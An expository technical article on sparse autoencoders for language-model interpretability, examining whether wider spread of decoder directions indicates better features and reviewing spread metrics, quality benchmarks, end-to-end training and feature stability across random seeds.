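# Does a wider spread of decoder directions mean better sparse autoencoder features?

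## What a sparse autoencoder learns, and how spread and quality are measured

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person would recognise, such as a country, a bug in a program or the letter that starts a word. The method is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a network produces its outputs by studying its internals.

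Researchers have no list of the concepts a language model uses, so they can only measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder's features indirectly. One of the easiest measures to compute is how far apart the decoder directions lie, which requires no text or human judgement. Some groups report a wide spread as a sign of good features, and some train for it. Whether spread indicates quality depends on what each measure captures, and several capture less than their names suggest.

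### Activations, features and superposition

As a language model reads text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of one). In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, the vector passed between layers has 2,304 entries. Studying a model's neurons one at a time is of limited use because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

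Work on sparse autoencoders starts from a different idea of where the meaning sits. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, state it in two parts. Networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in the space of activations, and they use almost perpendicular directions to fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions. A concept or variable that the network itself represents is a feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the token "Canada" as an example. The activation there might be a sum of the directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", each scaled by its strength:

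$$x = \sum_i m_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $m_i$ is its strength, which is zero for all but a few features on any given token.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced it in networks small enough to plot. The model compressed five features into two dimensions and recovered them with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. When features were usually present, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

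The error from packing features this way is easy to compute for the pentagon. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so a readout along one direction also picks up 31% of its neighbour's activation. This leakage is called interference. The two more distant directions have a cosine of −0.81, and the ReLU removes their negative contribution when no other feature is active. Sparse features are rarely active together, so the remaining errors are rare too. Higher dimensions can hold far more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension.

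Overlap is therefore not a fault in itself. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of some agreed type can still recover each one to a stated accuracy. The type of decoder makes a large difference. When two features share one dimension, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while the best linear decoder leaves half the variance of each unexplained. A network whose later layers filter out interference can pack its features closely, so a dictionary's directions may overlap because the network's own directions do.

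### The autoencoder

The activations arrive already added up, and the autoencoder has to recover the parts. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, it computes

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It takes the dot product of the activation $x$ with one learned row of weights per latent, adds an offset, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The output, $a$, is the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each latent's learned column by that latent's entry in $a$ and sums the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each latent therefore consists of an encoder row, which determines when it fires, and a decoder column, called its decoder direction, which is added to the reconstruction when it does. Older papers use "feature"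 for both the latent and the concept in the network, which makes it awkward to ask whether the two match.

Training lowers a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(a)$$

The squared error pulls the reconstruction towards the activation, and $S(a)$ penalises codes that use many latents. In the original design, $S$ is the sum of the latents' activations, so a latent could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving its activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation by the length of its direction, while other groups fix every direction at length one. Either way, the length doesn't affect what a latent represents, and all the cosines below refer to directions scaled to length one.

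L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which held roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. A researcher using a sparsity penalty can control L0 only indirectly, by adjusting $\lambda$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set L0 directly with a TopK design, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. The BatchTopK autoencoder, now a standard baseline, applies the same rule across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. A Matryoshka autoencoder nests several dictionaries inside one another, and the first latents must reconstruct the input without help from the later ones.

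This loss doesn't measure whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every point in the space, but it would contain no structure. Because a useless dictionary can still reconstruct well from few latents, researchers have looked for something else to measure.

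### Why a researcher might want the directions apart

The simplest reason to want a wider spread of decoder directions is that near-duplicates waste latents. A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and if two have nearly the same decoder direction, the second adds little to the first. It could have represented a feature that the dictionary lacks.

The forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* explains how ordinary training produces this waste. In its example, a network has three features, two of them common and often present together, and the third rare. An autoencoder with three latents ought to learn one latent per feature. But it can achieve a lower loss by learning one latent for the first common feature alone, one for the second alone, and one for the two together, because a single latent then fires when both are present, instead of two. This leaves no latent for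 the rare feature.

A simple example shows how easily a combination of common features can displace a rare one. Suppose the features are perpendicular, each has strength 1 when present, and the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the activations. Two separate latents firing together have a total activation of 2, while one combined latent needs only $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, which lowers the penalty by about 0.06 each time. Leaving out the rare feature raises the loss by about 0.9 each time it occurs, which is the squared error of 1 minus the 0.1 penalty its latent would have incurred. The combined latent therefore gives a lower overall loss if the rare feature occurs less than roughly one-fifteenth as often as the pair. Text easily meets this condition, since some concepts are thousands of times rarer than others. A wider dictionary need not help, because the extra latents may represent more mixtures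 of the common features in slightly different proportions.

Latents of this kind change the angles between decoder directions. If the directions for "red" and "square" are perpendicular, a latent that writes both in equal parts has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) trains decoder directions to lie apart because merged concepts create pairs of latents that are closer than the underlying features are. The post had already proposed a penalty on the sum of absolute cosines between all pairs of directions, along with a way to test the idea. If real features are close to perpendicular, the penalty should worsen reconstruction only slightly and reveal features that ordinary training had missed. If they are not, reconstruction should get much worse.

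Spread also affects the encoder. If all the decoder directions were perpendicular, the best way to detect a latent's direction would be to project the input onto that same direction, so the encoder and decoder would be identical. When other directions are close by, the encoder row has to point in a somewhat different direction to keep the latent from firing for its neighbours. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that, as this reasoning predicts, the nearer a latent's closest neighbour is, the less its encoder row resembles its decoder direction. Spread directions are simpler to detect, but that doesn't mean they are the right ones.

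That further step needs a claim about the network. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025), crediting the point to Till, notes that a dense vector has infinitely many decompositions, and that without near-perpendicularity an autoencoder may fail to recover the true features. Using near-perpendicularity to choose among decompositions relies on an assumption that the blog post *Feature Geometry* states explicitly. A well-trained network should distribute its feature directions evenly through the space, since that minimises interference. The post also gives reasons to doubt this. Fine-tuning may skew the arrangement, the spaces are so large that an even distribution might take very long to reach, and real networks probably never reach the minimum of their loss.

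The proposal to penalize similar decoder directions included a warning that too strong a penalty would get in the way if true features are sometimes somewhat aligned. A commenter doubted that the problem was urgent, and suggested that splitting one feature into several latents is a milder error than merging unrelated features into one, because a researcher can still trace how the network computes with the smaller pieces. On that view, closeness between directions would be a minor problem. The proposal's author mostly agreed, but added that splitting also risks leaving less common features with no latent at all, not even as part of a combination.

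### Three things that go by the name of coverage

The argument for spread is that decoder directions that lie farther apart should cover more of what the network represents. But "coverage" refers to three different quantities, and a dictionary can do well on one and badly on another.

Direction spread depends only on the cosines between a single dictionary's decoder directions, so calculating it doesn't require any text, the encoder, or the network under study.

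Novelty compares one dictionary with another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary contains anything that a smaller one lacks by inserting latents from the larger into the smaller and measuring the change in reconstruction error. The error fell if a latent added new information and rose if the enlarged dictionary now represented the same information twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they counted a latent as novel if its highest cosine with any direction in the other dictionary was below a threshold. The threshold was 0.7 for dictionaries trained on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and 0.4 for Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Korznikov and colleagues use 0.2 for the latents they call unique. A percentage of "new" latents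 therefore means little without its threshold, since a latent whose best match has a cosine of 0.5 would be novel by the GPT-2 threshold but not unique by Korznikov's.

The rule for matching latents across autoencoders also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares two rules for autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point. One pairs each latent with its closest counterpart, even if other latents share that match, and the other requires one-to-one pairs. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) averages the closest-counterpart cosines over whole dictionaries and calls the result mean max cosine similarity. This is easy to confuse with the usual measure of direction spread, which is also a mean of maximum cosines but is computed within one dictionary. A high value between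 two dictionaries is reassuring because it means that both training runs found the same directions, whereas a high value within one dictionary means that its latents nearly repeat each other.

Concept coverage needs a list of known concepts. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, obtained one by studying language models trained on records of chess and Othello games, where the state of the board supplies the concepts. For chess they wrote down one yes-or-no property for each of twelve piece types on each of 64 squares, 768 in all, such as "there is a knight on F3". They then treated each latent as a detector that is on whenever its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and scored it by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a detector misses few cases and raises few false alarms. Coverage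 is the best score for each property, averaged over the list $\mathcal{G}$:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g)$$

where $\phi_{i,t}$ is latent $i$ with its cut-off at fraction $t$. A dictionary with a perfect detector for half of the properties, and detectors scoring 0.4 for the rest, would get 0.7. The list is the weak point. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the metric depends on researchers' preconceptions, and a latent for something real that nobody thought to write down earns nothing.

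Two hypothetical changes to a dictionary show how direction spread, novelty and concept coverage differ. Adding an exact copy of every latent sharply reduces direction spread on the usual measure. It doesn't change the share of latents that are novel relative to another dictionary, or concept coverage, because the best detector for each concept is as good as before. Replacing every decoder direction with a random one makes the spread wide, and nearly every direction counts as novel at any of the thresholds above, since a random direction has no close counterpart in another dictionary. Spread and novelty are then both high even though the directions have lost all connection with the network.

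### Two formulas for spread, and what random directions score

Write $d_1, \dots, d_h$ for the decoder directions of a dictionary with $h$ latents. Nearest-neighbour similarity, in the form that Korznikov and colleagues use, finds the closest other direction for each latent and averages the cosines:

$$s_{\text{nn}} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\ \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Mean pairwise similarity averages the absolute cosine over all pairs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who use it as a guide to the right L0, call it $c_{\text{dec}}$:

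$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\ |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Low values mean wide spread on both measures, and a dictionary of random directions is the natural baseline for judging what counts as low. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions very nearly follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 2{,}304$, the standard deviation is 1/48, or 0.021, and the average absolute cosine is $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or 0.0166. A direction's nearest neighbour is the one with which it has the largest cosine. Among 65,535 other random directions, that cosine is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above zero, which is 4.3/48, or 0.09.

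There is also a limit on how far any arrangement can go. Collect all the cosines in an $h \times h$ table. Its diagonal adds up to $h$, since every direction has a cosine of 1 with itself, and because the directions live in $n$ dimensions the table has at most $n$ nonzero eigenvalues. Those eigenvalues must sum to $h$, so their squares sum to at least $h^2/n$, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared cosines. Taking away the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries gives a minimum for the mean squared cosine. The largest absolute cosine cannot be smaller than the square root of that minimum:

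$$\max_{i \neq j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)| \ \geq\ \sqrt{\frac{h-n}{n(h-1)}}$$

This is the Welch bound, which equals 0.0205 for 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions. The table gives the same calculations for a typical Gemma Scope dictionary and for the largest GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues studied.

| Latents | Dimensions | Mean absolute cosine, random | Nearest neighbour, random | Welch bound |
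|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 2,304 | 0.017 | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| 16,384 | 2,304 | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.019 |
| 98,304 | 768 | 0.029 | 0.158 | 0.036 |

With a nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.15, decoder directions would be slightly more spread out than random ones in the GPT-2 dictionary, but much less spread out than random ones in either Gemma dictionary. Raw values are comparable only between dictionaries of the same size trained on activations of the same dimension.

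The bound also leaves little room to improve the average overlap. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.0208, and the minimum is 0.0205. A random dictionary therefore already has almost the lowest possible total squared overlap. Training can still change whether that overlap is spread thinly across all pairs or concentrated in a few.

That choice affects the two formulas very differently. Suppose every direction in a random dictionary of 65,536 has an exact copy, so that half of the latents are redundant. Nearest-neighbour similarity is then 1, its worst possible value. Mean pairwise similarity barely changes, rising from 0.01662 to 0.01664, because each latent has a cosine of 1 with only one of the 65,535 others, which adds about 1/65,535, or 0.000015, to the average.

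A dictionary could contain 28 copies of each of 2,304 perpendicular directions, for 64,512 latents in total. Almost every pair would be exactly perpendicular, so mean pairwise similarity would be only 0.0004, one-fortieth of the value for random directions. By that measure the dictionary would be extremely well spread, even though 27 of every 28 latents would be redundant. Mean pairwise similarity should therefore never be used to test for duplicates.

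Mean pairwise similarity clearly shows contamination that affects all latents slightly. If every direction in a random dictionary picks up a small component, 0.2 of its length, along one shared line, any two directions have a cosine of around 0.04. Mean pairwise similarity then more than doubles, from 0.017 to 0.040, while nearest-neighbour similarity rises only from 0.09 to about 0.13. Duplication shows up in nearest-neighbour similarity instead, so two papers that both report "decoder cosine similarity" may be describing different faults.

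Nearest-neighbour similarity keeps the sign of the cosine, whereas $c_{\text{dec}}$ discards it, so two latents pointing in exactly opposite directions count as far apart on the first measure and as completely overlapping on the second. Elhage and colleagues found such opposite pairs in small networks, where they stored two features in one dimension. Dead latents, which never fire on a large sample of text, also affect both averages unless the researcher removes them first, because they still have decoder directions. They made up about 65% of the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

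*Feature Geometry* uses a third measure, the share of pairs of decoder directions whose cosine is below −0.1 or above 0.1. In a random dictionary of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, only about two hundred of the 134 million pairs should fall outside that range, so even modest clustering raises the share noticeably. The measure does not distinguish near-duplicates from pairs that are merely related.

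### Measures of quality

Most of the remaining measurements need activations from the network, and some also need labelled examples. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a commonly used benchmark that includes eight measures of quality.

Explained variance measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activations:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

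where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An autoencoder whose squared error is a fifth of what one would get by always guessing the average explains 80% of the variance. The measure weighs all parts of the activation by size alone, and the part that goes missing may be small and still important to the network.

Loss recovered looks at what the network can do with the reconstruction. The researcher runs the network, replaces its activations at one layer with the autoencoder's output, and records how well it still predicts the next token. The score is

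$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the prediction loss of the untouched network, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss with all the activations at that layer set to zero. If those are 3.0, 3.2 and 12.0, the score is 8.8/9.0, or 98%. Setting a whole layer to zero wrecks a language model, so $H_0$ is enormous and mediocre reconstructions look excellent. Gao and colleagues give a sobering conversion for their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and scored 98.2% by this method. With its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. Small differences near the top of this scale can stand for large differences in what the dictionary captures.

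The automated interpretability score rates each latent separately. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then receives new passages, some that activate the latent and some random, and predicts from the description which ones activate it. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. Researchers use it as a stand-in for monosemanticity, which means that a latent fires for only one coherent concept, but a description can be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" but got a high score, under an earlier version of the method, for the description "stop". The score also doesn't measure redundancy. A copy of a well-described latent is as easy to describe as the original, so adding such duplicates to a dictionary doesn't lower its score.

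Sparse probing starts with a concept the researcher chooses, such as positive sentiment. The researcher picks the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy with $k = 1$ means that a single latent tracks the concept well. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on 61 labelled datasets, fitting a classifier to each latent separately and keeping the best. They say the test's main weakness is that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Concept coverage has a similar weakness.

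Absorption is a way for a latent to fail, and it usually comes up together with feature splitting. In feature splitting, one feature is divided among several narrower latents as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues describe a latent for base64 text, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. In absorption, the general latent survives but doesn't fire on some inputs that have its feature. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" can add the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction along with its own, and the general latent for S then need not fire on that word. This improves the sparsity term because one latent is active instead of two. A researcher who relied on the "starts with S" latent would find that it works on most S-words but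 fails on an arbitrary few.

The usual absorption test uses first letters because they are easy to check. In the procedure described in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the post that first released the benchmark, a supervised classifier learns the direction for "starts with S" from the network's activations and serves as the reference. Sparse probing then finds the main latents for the letter. To allow for splitting, a further latent is added to the set if it improves the F1 score by more than 0.03. The test then looks at words on which the main latents fail and the classifier succeeds. A word counts as a case of absorption if some other latent fires there, has a cosine of at least 0.025 with the classifier's direction, and supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along that direction. Because an absorbing latent partly copies the direction of the general one,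 absorption should bring decoder directions closer together.

Composition is the merging of independent features into one latent. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can instead learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and needs only one active latent per object. To detect such latents, they train a smaller sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. In one case, it split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Korznikov and colleagues define the composition rate as the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE explains when it uses four parts per direction and has a quarter as many latents as the original autoencoder. A lower rate means that the directions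 are harder to build from common parts. The composition rate and spread both measure decoder geometry, so a fall in both is weaker evidence than a fall in two unrelated measures would be.

Spurious correlation removal checks whether a dictionary keeps two concepts in separate latents. The researcher trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses on deliberately skewed data in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so that it picks up gender along with profession. Next come the latents most closely tied to gender: the researcher sets them to zero and tests the classifier on balanced data. The score is the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement available,

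$$\frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

with $A_{\text{base}}$ the accuracy before the intervention, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ that of a classifier trained directly on profession. Going from 60% to 80% when 95% is possible scores 0.57. If gender sits in a handful of latents that carry little else, removing them helps a lot. If the dictionary has smeared it over hundreds, or tied it up with profession, removing a few does not.

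RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, tests how editing latents changes the network's behaviour. The autoencoder encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a learned mask selects which latent values to carry over from Tokyo to Paris. After decoding, the altered activation goes back into the network. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how well the other attributes are preserved. Of all the measures here, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues' use of RAVEL comes closest to testing whether a latent controls one thing in the network without affecting the rest, which is what most users of a dictionary want to know.

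## End-to-end training: close neighbours read as a sign of feature splitting

Ordinary training pushes a sparse autoencoder to reproduce everything in the activations, including parts that don't affect the network's predictions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argued that this wastes latents on fine distinctions in the text that the network never uses. They trained autoencoders to preserve the network's output instead, and judged the result partly by how similar each decoder direction was to its nearest neighbour. This was an early comparison of training objectives based partly on direction spread.

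### Three objectives

Local training uses the standard loss, which is the squared error between the activations $x_l$ at a single layer $l$ and their reconstruction $\hat{x}_l$, plus the sparsity penalty $\lambda\,S(a)$.

End-to-end training drops the squared error. The network first runs as normal and produces a probability for every possible next token, $y$. It then runs again with $\hat{x}_l$ in place of $x_l$, and the later layers turn the reconstruction into a new set of probabilities, $\hat{y}$. The loss compares the two using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero only when they match:

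$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda\,S(a)$$

The network's own weights stay frozen, so training changes only the autoencoder. Nothing in this loss requires $\hat{x}_l$ to resemble $x_l$, and Braun and colleagues saw a danger in that freedom. The reconstruction might lead the later layers to the right prediction by a route that the network does not normally take. Their remaining objective therefore also compares the activations at each later layer with and without the replacement:

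$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda\,S(a) + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{x}_k - x_k\|^2$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term. The loss still doesn't include the error at layer $l$ itself, so the autoencoder can leave out anything that the later layers don't use.

### Fewer latents for the same loss

The main experiments used three layers of GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Each dictionary started with 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, with a range of sparsity penalties. Braun and colleagues also trained some autoencoders on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on short, simple stories. End-to-end training needed fewer latents there too, but they ran few of the other analyses on that model.

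The closer analysis used three dictionaries from layer 6 of GPT-2 that raised the network's prediction loss by similar amounts. A latent counts as live if it fired at least once on 500,000 tokens.

| Objective | Rise in prediction loss | L0 | Live latents | Nearest-neighbour similarity, relative to local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 | – |
| End-to-end | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.166 lower |
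| End-to-end plus downstream | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.04 lower |

The local dictionary used 2.5 times as many latents per token as the end-to-end one to preserve the same performance. Training the local dictionary on twice as much data or making it larger barely helped. But the end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

The interpretability results are less clear. Braun and colleagues computed automated interpretability scores for about 200 latents per dictionary. Among dictionaries with similar prediction loss, those trained with the downstream term scored higher than local ones by 0.08 at layer 2 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.13) and 0.10 at layer 6 (0.05 to 0.16). At layer 10 the difference was 0.02, and the interval included zero. Among dictionaries matched on L0, the number of latents active at once, the differences at the three layers were −0.01, −0.01 and 0.03, and all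 the intervals included zero. The advantage may therefore come from having fewer active latents, which raising the sparsity penalty would also achieve with any other method.

They ran this comparison only for the objective with the downstream term. The purely end-to-end dictionary, which had by far the widest spread, has no interpretability score.

### From clustered directions to split features

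Latents that split from the same feature tend to have similar decoder directions, so a dictionary with a lot of splitting should have high nearest-neighbour similarity. Braun and colleagues therefore took the local dictionary's tighter clustering as a sign that it splits features more. The gaps in the table are not sampling noise, because their 95% intervals are 0.163 to 0.168 for the end-to-end dictionary and 0.037 to 0.043 for the one with the downstream term. The different numbers of live latents don't explain the gaps either. Among random directions in 768 dimensions, going from 26,000 to 15,000 lowers nearest-neighbour similarity by only about 0.005.

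The evidence that clustering indicates splitting is weaker. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in meaning between two close directions, and call it a proxy. In their appendix, dictionaries with fewer live latents had higher nearest-neighbour similarity within each type of training. If similarity tracked splitting, the smaller dictionaries would split features more, but splitting is supposed to increase as dictionaries grow. The appendix also describes the rise in similarity as "less feature splitting", which contradicts the main text's reading. Braun and colleagues suggest that spread may depend more on L0 or prediction loss than on the number of live latents. The three dictionaries in the table match on loss, but their L0 differs by a factor of up to 2.5. L0 could explain part of the gap between them, but probably not all of it, since the same ordering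 appeared in almost all of the runs.

Their inspection of individual latents gives better evidence, but the evidence is mixed. They plotted the decoder directions of the local dictionary and the one with the downstream term on a two-dimensional map that places similar directions together. In a region of latents for "by" and "from", those from the local dictionary fired on narrow phrases such as "led by", "posted by" and "killed by", while those from the other dictionary fired on the words in a broad range of contexts, as they should if the local dictionary splits features more. But in a region for the marker that separates documents, the dictionary with the downstream term had 48 latents and the local one had 2, so the supposedly less split dictionary was more finely divided there.

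A region at layer 10 fits the splitting interpretation even less well. It held 593 local latents and only 2 from the other dictionary. The latents had no obvious common theme, but they all pointed away from the direction in which the activations vary most. When Braun and colleagues replaced the activations' component along that direction with its value from unrelated text, at every token except the first, the network's predictions hardly changed. Local training reproduces this component because it is large, and this pulls together the directions of otherwise unrelated latents. These latents seem wasteful, since they encode something the network barely uses, but they are not fragments of one feature.

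The L0 and loss figures are therefore the main evidence that end-to-end training avoids useless distinctions, and the cosines add little to it. If a dictionary with coarser latents preserves the network's predictions just as well, the finer ones were probably unnecessary.

### A second random seed

Braun and colleagues then retrained each type of autoencoder with a different random seed, which changed the initial weights and the sample of text. For each latent, they found the closest decoder direction in the retrained dictionary. Local training produced similar directions both times, as did training with the downstream term, but purely end-to-end training did not. Many different sets of latents can evidently produce the same output, and the loss does not favour any one of them.

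Of the three dictionaries, the one with the widest spread was also the least reproducible, so a researcher choosing by low nearest-neighbour similarity would have picked it. Adding the downstream term removed most of the gain in spread (0.126 of the 0.166) but made the latents reproducible.

A possible defence of end-to-end training is that only the decoder directions vary between runs. Many changes to an activation have almost no effect on the output, so two runs might detect the same things but use different directions to represent them. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that did the work, summarised it in a forum post, where a reader raised this possibility and later tested it. The reader took pairs of latents from two seeds and computed their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The similarity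 was much lower for end-to-end dictionaries than for the others, so their latents also differed in what they detected.

The same reader found a weakness in how the comparison matches latents. Suppose four latents in one dictionary surround one latent in another. All four count as well matched when the first dictionary is compared to the second, but only one latent does when the order is reversed. The score depends on this order and can hide the splitting that the study was about. Matching a subset of the latents one-to-one gave results in the same direction, so the conclusion stands.

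### What recurs when training is repeated

The good reproducibility of the local dictionaries has not carried over to newer designs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* counts a latent as shared between two seeds if its encoder and decoder vectors both match the same latent in the other dictionary, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. By this test, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%, and across nine seeds about 35% of latents appeared in only one run. The older ReLU design, which Braun and colleagues used, was more stable than TopK.

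That extra stability comes with worse reconstruction. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 from 96 seeds. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. With 64 latents active, 52% of the latents in TopK dictionaries were stable and 10% were unstable. In a ReLU dictionary with nearly the same L0, 81% were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

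Within one dictionary, stability is more informative. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing a set of stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, since unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the network's predictions much more. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meaning. When the researchers trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still got high automated interpretability scores but almost none were stable, so measuring stability detects a failure that those scores miss.

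But an unstable latent can still reflect real structure. The unstable directions from one seed span much the same part of the activation space as those from another, even though the individual directions differ. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 true features in a two-dimensional plane and 80 in general positions. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, while latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because the training objective did not fix which directions to use within the plane. In language models, some latents that aren't shared between seeds also have precise descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

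Stability across seeds doesn't guarantee a correct latent either. In the earlier example of two common features and a rare one, a latent for the common pair lowers the loss whatever the starting weights, so every seed may learn the same mixture. Agreement between runs shows that the data and the objective favour a direction, but not that the network uses it as a unit.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents with close neighbours were more likely to come back in other seeds. For each latent in TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, they measured crowding as the average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours, then checked whether the latent came back in two other seeds. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the more crowded of the two was the stable one 82% of the time. Firing frequency identified the stable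 one only 61% of the time. They had expected isolated directions to be the stable ones, because every seed would be forced to find them, while a crowded region would leave room for alternatives.

A latent in a crowded region could pass the test by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues also compared when the latents fired. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of second-best matches had almost none, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. Exact or near duplicates were very rare, so they did not explain the crowding. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that repeatedly take up several latents, and that isolated directions may be accidents of initialisation. Their evidence comes from small models and TopK autoencoders, and all their runs were trained on the text in the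 same order, which makes agreement easier. Still, a penalty that pushes neighbours apart would act most strongly on the latents that were most reproducible in these dictionaries.

Another way to test for splitting is to change the dictionary size, because splitting should make the latents of a small dictionary disappear from larger ones. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary, including those 32 times the size.

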